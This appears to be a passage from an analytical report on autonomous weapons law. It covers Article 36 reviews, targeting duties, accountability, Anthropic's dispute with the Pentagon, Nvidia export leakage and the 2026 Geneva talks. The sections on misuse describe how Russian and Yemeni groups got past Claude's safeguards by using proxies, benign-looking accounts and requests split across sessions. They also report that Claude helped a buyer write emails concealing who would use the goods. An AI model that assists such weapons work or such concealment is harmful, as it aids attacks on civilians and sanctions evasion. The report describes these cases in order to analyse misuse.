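Besides the tests, the road weapon needs a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires each member country to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. For a weapon that uses a classifier, the answer to the third question depends on error rates, so the lawyers need the testers' results.

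The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so Article 36 of the protocol doesn't bind it. US policy still requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon, even one exempt from senior review.

Australia did ratify the protocol, and its defence department reviews weapons under Article 36. According to Sari, the department's 2024 guide defines a weapon broadly enough to cover "intangible" devices, and its definition of a weapon system includes the equipment that the weapon needs to function. An Australian review of the road weapon should therefore examine the classifier as well as the gun. At United Nations talks, Australia has presented Article 36 reviews as one stage in a system of control that also includes design, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after an operation.

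American and Australian controls differ mainly in who must approve a weapon. American policy also requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, while Australia has relied mostly on the legal and military controls it applies to weapons in general. Under the American procedure, senior officials must take a position on each new weapon it covers, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive the procedure. An Australian minister can't waive the treaty obligation to review new weapons under Article 36 in the same way. However, Article 36 is vague about how to carry out a review, and no outside body checks the result. Neither country normally publishes its reviews, so the public can't tell whether they were thorough.

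### Verifying a target that nobody has seen yet

An attack with a lawful weapon can still be unlawful. Distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the danger to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

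For the road weapon, distinction requires telling an enemy tank from a bus, while proportionality depends on who is standing beside the vehicle. A very accurate classifier can help with distinction but may provide no information about the people nearby. Precaution includes asking whether another weapon, such as a drone with a video link, would give someone a better view before firing.

Sari argues that people misunderstand how autonomous weapons fit these duties because they picture target selection as a single choice. NATO uses a series of filters, in which staff also rank lawful targets and estimate civilian harm before troops make the final identification. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff apply the same kinds of test in a shorter, less formal process.

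An autonomous weapon takes over a small part of this process, near the end, by matching an object to a profile that people have chosen. Sari therefore thinks such a weapon never selects a target entirely by itself. At the United Nations, government experts have argued about whether "select" includes the human choice of a category or only the machine's choice of an individual object. Sari would rather ask which parts of the work people do and which the machine does.

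His account of verification, in which the duty continues after activation, can be applied to the road weapon as follows.

| Part of verification | What people can do beforehand | What remains after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Study the enemy and the traffic | Detect the vehicle that is there now |
| Judge its reliability | Test the sensor and classifier | Notice that fog or dust has made the reading doubtful |
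| Decide the legal status | Establish that enemy tanks are lawful targets | Notice that the crew is surrendering |
| Identify the individual target | Nothing, if nobody knows which tank will come | Match this vehicle to the profile |

The order of these steps also affects proportionality. Sari points out that attackers can weigh harm to civilians against military advantage only once they have verified that the target is military. If they can't finish verifying the target when they switch the weapon on, they can't finish weighing the harm either. For example, an officer might assume that destroying any tank justifies some damage to the road, but might not know that the next tank will stop outside a school.

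One objection to Sari's argument is that the law places these duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a machine can't have a legal duty. I think the argument still holds if the classifier is a tool that people use to carry out their own duty, as they might use binoculars. Whether they have done everything feasible then depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the tool in that place, which leads back to the 6,000 trials. But a person using binoculars still makes the decision, whereas nobody looks at the target before the road weapon fires. The ICRC's demand that people complete the legal assessment beforehand is safer for civilians, and would rule out the weapon almost everywhere that traffic is mixed.

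### How rules of engagement become settings

Governments control much of the use of force through rules of engagement, which turn political judgments, such as how much risk of a wider war is acceptable, into orders. With an autonomous weapon, somebody also has to turn those orders into settings.

| Political judgment | Rule of engagement | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Don't draw a neighbouring country into the war | No attacks across the border | A boundary on the map |
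| Shooting down an airliner would be a disaster | Identify aircraft by more than one method | No automatic fire on the radar label alone |
| Defend the ship, but not at any price | Automatic fire only during an attack | Manual mode at other times |
| Spare soldiers who surrender | Hold fire at a sign of surrender | Often none |

Engineers can encode a border almost perfectly as a system setting, but they may have no way to encode surrender. Many rules of engagement also allow soldiers to fire at someone who shows "hostile intent", which a person infers from behaviour and context. An engineer has to replace intent with something measurable, such as speed towards a ship, and this can change the rule without any politician or commander having agreed to it.

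NATO limits the categories of target and, as Sari notes, requires extra approval for some sensitive ones. An officer who widens the target profile in the field could undo those decisions in a few seconds, so it matters who has permission to change the settings. By contrast, one problem in the Tornado's loss was that nobody had narrowed Patriot's missile criteria to suit Iraq.

A change of political mood can also affect the settings. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Hegseth's September 2025 promise of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". The slogan doesn't change the laws of war, but officers who hear it may choose a lower firing threshold or a larger area while staying within their written orders.

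### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Suppose the road weapon kills a family in a van, although the Army tested it properly, senior officials approved it, and the commander used it only where the approval allowed. The classifier made one of the rare errors that everyone knew were possible.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that such cases reveal an accountability gap. The laws of war treat each attack as the result of a human decision, and international criminal law generally requires intent connected to a particular attack. If a jammed drone finds a target that nobody has seen, no person chose that target. A court would be unlikely to convict the commander for a death he couldn't foresee, and there may be no record of what the drone detected. The paper calls for new obligations for governments and liability for manufacturers, preferably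 in a treaty.

Defenders of the existing law reply that commanders remain responsible because they decide to release the weapon. If they send it into a crowded town without knowing how it will behave, they have failed to take precautions, whatever the software does next. Artillery crews also fire at places where they can't see everyone, and not knowing exactly whom they will hit is no defence. Some war crimes cases, notably at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, have gone further and treated recklessness as enough for criminal responsibility.

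The drone attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is a weaker example of the gap than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests when he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They reportedly sent the drone to a particular gas station, which was probably an unlawful target, so a prosecutor could concentrate on the people who planned the attack. Proving who they were would be difficult, as it would be if a pilot had flown the drone.

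Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the family in the van, because everyone followed the rules and there may be no crime. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty, but an honest mistake after proper precautions may not be a violation. American law also protects military contractors from many lawsuits over designs that the government approved. The presidential order of June 2026 makes commanders personally accountable, but according to Small Wars Journal's summary, this applies to duties about censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not to mistaken attacks.

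This outcome also occurs when humans decide to fire. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and soldiers often kill the wrong people without committing a crime. Automatic fire makes the problem worse by dividing the decision among programmers, testers, senior officials and a commander, each of whom can reasonably say someone else was responsible.

Measuring a weapon's error rate before approving it also creates evidence that human errors rarely leave. If officials approve a weapon with a known false-positive rate of 1 in 2,000, and it examines 10,000 harmless vehicles, they should expect it to fire at about five of them. The officials accepted that number in advance, even though they did not intend any particular death. An inquiry could ask them to justify it if the Army had kept the test results and the weapon had recorded what it fired at.

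## Suppliers, export controls and treaties

The Pentagon can waive its own directive on autonomous weapons, so people who want firmer limits have looked for them outside the armed forces. A company can refuse to supply software, a government can restrict the sale of parts, and states can agree on a treaty. All three methods were seriously tested in 2026 and prevented little.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

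The Pentagon has used Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work but kept contractual prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

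In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government went much further than ending its contract with Anthropic. President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

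Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reports that Amodei said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic could therefore agree later if the models improve.

The Pentagon held that the government should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with critical software if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

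Thayer has a point, because nobody elected Anthropic and outsiders can't easily check how it interprets its own terms. But the company probably knows more than its customer about how its models fail. A customer that dislikes the terms can also buy from someone else without barring its contractors from using Claude for payroll.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used more than one legal power against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. A federal trial court in California heard one case. Anthropic filed the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because it concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

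| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refusal to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | California | Final ruling for Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Anthropic argued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government was excluding it for disagreeing. Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour, and in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

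The appeals judges gave the government much more latitude. In April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital technology in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. Like Amodei, the judges said the models were unpredictable, but they drew the opposite conclusion about who should control their use.

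Katsas wrote the September opinion, which found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no hostile motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

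That request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems for now. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal stopped

Anthropic's refusal has kept its own models out of uses it objected to, but there is no sign that it has delayed any autonomous weapon. Hegseth quickly signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). A refusal would work as a limit only if every capable supplier joined it, and each has a financial reason not to.

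Human Rights Watch also writes that the Pentagon's January memo apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. That claim seems too strong, because the phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, no published text has replaced it, and news agencies still described it as the American position in November.

Most weapons that fire on a classifier's label don't use a model like Claude. The Phalanx applies a few rules about speed and heading, and Ukrainian developers train small networks that run on cheap chips. The military's best-known use of Claude was to help plan strikes on Iran, and the prohibition on autonomous warfare didn't obviously cover that use, since people approved the targets. A supplier's veto would matter more if armies used general-purpose models to assign targets to many drones at once.

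### The Russian developers who used Claude

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon, developers in Russia were using Claude to build the kind of weapon the company objected to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes these developers, who the company thinks were a small team of freelancers doing both civilian and military work.

The team was trying to build a swarm of small attack drones, in a project called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software that would let the drones share information, steer themselves to a target and detonate. A small language model on each drone would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The system could select targets, including any it classified as "person", and order a detonation without human involvement.

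The developers trained their classifier on Ukrainian combat footage collected from the internet. They sorted its labels into "enemy" and "friendly" and put Russian equipment on the friendly list. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians. If there was none, then even with accurate labels the software could not have distinguished civilians from military targets, which is the most important distinction in the laws of war.

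It is unclear how close the project came to a working weapon. The team ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight or attack. The developers claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic's account is the only one, and a company has an interest in describing misuse that it caught. But the account is also unflattering to Anthropic, because the team began work in mid-May 2026 and got a good deal of help before the company banned its accounts.

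Spotting such customers is difficult. The Russian team hid its location by connecting through rented servers, and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A weapons group in Yemen, which Anthropic describes in the same publication, split its work into many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of that group's requests.

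A ban also can't remove software that is already written. Claude Code saved the Russian team's software in the team's files, and a model that runs on a drone doesn't need an Anthropic account. The developers can continue with another company's model or one they run themselves, though perhaps more slowly. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. As free models also improve, losing an account will matter less.

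Some developers obtain technology without the supplier's consent. Another Russian group, whose methods resemble state espionage, stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned. The group also learned from the theft which parts the drone used and who supplied them.

### Nvidia computers in Russian drones

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia are among several Russian weapons with Nvidia parts such as the Jetson Orin computer. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports nine entries for Nvidia in a public Ukrainian database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. The entries cover weapons including the Lancet, the V2U and the Shahed. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022.

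The parts arrive through resale. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found customs records showing that more than $108 million worth of Nvidia products had reached Russia through over 300 companies since the full-scale invasion (Morales, 2026, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*). The companies were in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland, and American or European sanctions already covered most of the goods when they were shipped (Faisal, 2026, *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*). The total includes all kinds of Nvidia products, so it doesn't show how many Jetsons Russia bought or how many went into weapons.

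An export control forbids companies to send listed goods to a particular country or buyer without a licence. American controls also cover resale abroad, but officials have to find the reseller first. Nvidia may lawfully sell a computer to a distributor, who lawfully sells it to a small shop, and only the shop's shipment breaks the rules. Morales notes that most of the 300 companies exported to Russia only once. Blacklisting such a company afterwards achieves little, because the buyer has already moved on to another one.

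One Russian buyer, who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude for this sort of work, though Anthropic doesn't mention Nvidia parts in his case. Claude helped him find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong for European goods, and write emails that concealed who would use the goods.

Checking customers more carefully has the same problem as classifying vehicles on an open road, where false flags can outnumber correct ones because targets are rare. Suppose 100,000 customers buy small AI computers in a year and 100 of them are secretly buying for Russian drone makers. A check that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. Only about one flagged customer in 12 would be a front, and the rest would be legitimate buyers such as robotics students, factories and camera makers. Sellers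 could afford to investigate every flagged customer if each order were worth millions, as orders for data-centre chips often are, but they would lose money investigating orders for computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

Export controls can still raise the price and limit the quantity, which matters more for mass production than for tests. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. At that rate, putting a $300 Jetson in every drone would cost about $8 million a year. If smuggling tripled the price, the total would be about $24 million, slightly more than the average annual value of all the Nvidia products that Yle traced. Jetsons for a trial of a hundred drones would cost only $90,000 at the higher price. Export controls therefore couldn't have prevented a few test attacks on one city, but they might make it expensive to put the same computer in every drone.

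That effect lasts only while the developers need this particular part. The Molniya's basic guidance already works without identifying its target, and if Jetsons became scarce, Russia could use weaker chips and accept a cruder classifier. A cruder classifier would be bad for civilians if commanders still let the drones choose targets.

### One objection is enough in Geneva

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose five protocols cover particular weapons and include rules on mapping and fencing minefields. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. The advantage is that countries with powerful armies stay in the talks, since the other members can't outvote them, but any of those countries can also block a rule that would constrain it.

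When the convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under the convention for more than ten years. A clear majority of states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. By Thursday evening, it included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

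The last session ran through Friday night. At around 2 a.m., delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The conference adopted that version on Saturday 21 November. According to JURIST, a legal news service, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia and the United States can still each block it.

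Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation resisted even the word "negotiate" and reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States objected to binding rules and preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, but its position had much the same effect on the text as Russia's.

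Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that governments wrote the laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count is generous, since being open to talks doesn't commit a government to signing anything, but it suggests the proposal would have done well in a vote.

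Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The new mandate at least calls for the experts to draft something, and it has an end date. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could negotiate without the consensus rule, as the countries that banned antipersonnel mines did. A treaty made that way would probably be stronger, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and neither has joined the mine ban.

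### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) calls for bans on weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people directly. For all others, states would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. In a working paper for the August talks, the ICRC (2026) adds that the permitted targets should be military by nature.

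The proposal would probably apply as follows to some of the weapons and uses described so far.

| Weapon and target | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | Allowed, with limits |
| A Harpy diving on an air defence radar | Allowed, with limits on area and time |
| A drone choosing enemy tanks on a closed road | Allowed, with limits |
| A drone choosing propane tanks at a gas station | Forbidden, because the tanks are civilian by nature |
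| A sentry gun firing at people without an operator | Banned |
| Software that lists people for officers to approve | Not covered |

Under these rules an autonomous weapon could still kill people, such as a tank's crew, as long as its target is the vehicle and not a person. This distinction is reasonably clear to developers, who know whether "person" is on the list of targets. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, since a software update could add the label in seconds without changing how the drone looks.

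The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to define. It would cover weapons whose users can't predict the outcome of using force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Users of the Phalanx don't know which missile it will shoot at, but its behaviour is fairly predictable. A neural network may be just as predictable in the surroundings where engineers tested it, but much less so elsewhere. Negotiators would have to decide how much testing is enough, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify either.

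The ICRC points to the convention's 1995 protocol, which banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much. Jamming and fast missiles give them strong reasons to want autonomous weapons, and many already own some.

The talks also leave out target lists. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason, and gave the American strikes on Iran as an example. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not have affected Lavender, because officers formally approved the names.

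### Could weapons that recognise targets spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a weapon able to recognise its target will kill fewer civilians than one that can't. The road example shows how this could be true. On the open road, where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, about half the vehicles the classifier fired at would be civilian. If an army instead fired unguided shells at passing vehicles there, 99 in 100 of the vehicles it hit would be civilian. A treaty that left the army with only the shells would make things worse for civilians.

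The argument depends on what the weapon replaces. If the army would otherwise have held fire on the open road, or sent a pilot who would have looked at each vehicle first, the new weapon saves no civilians and puts more of them in danger. Commanders given a cheap weapon with a reputation for precision could easily start attacking in places they used to avoid.

The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is good evidence that precise weapons aren't enough to protect civilians, but it doesn't show that target recognition caused the harm. In Gaza, lax targeting rules probably did more harm than misidentified targets.

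The Red Cross also has an ethical objection, which would apply even if a machine that selects people to kill made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. One of its experts said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", JURIST reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said in August that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would want to see error rates before opposing such weapons, but nobody has published any for a weapon that targets people.

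In practice the two sides could agree on more than they do. The proposed treaty would still allow munitions that recognise tanks and radars, and the argument that such weapons spare civilians is strongest for these. A ban on targeting people also would not obviously stop engineers from teaching a weapon to recognise them and hold fire. The makers of the drone that flew towards the gas station in Zaporizhzhia could have added a second classifier that looked for people and called off the attack.
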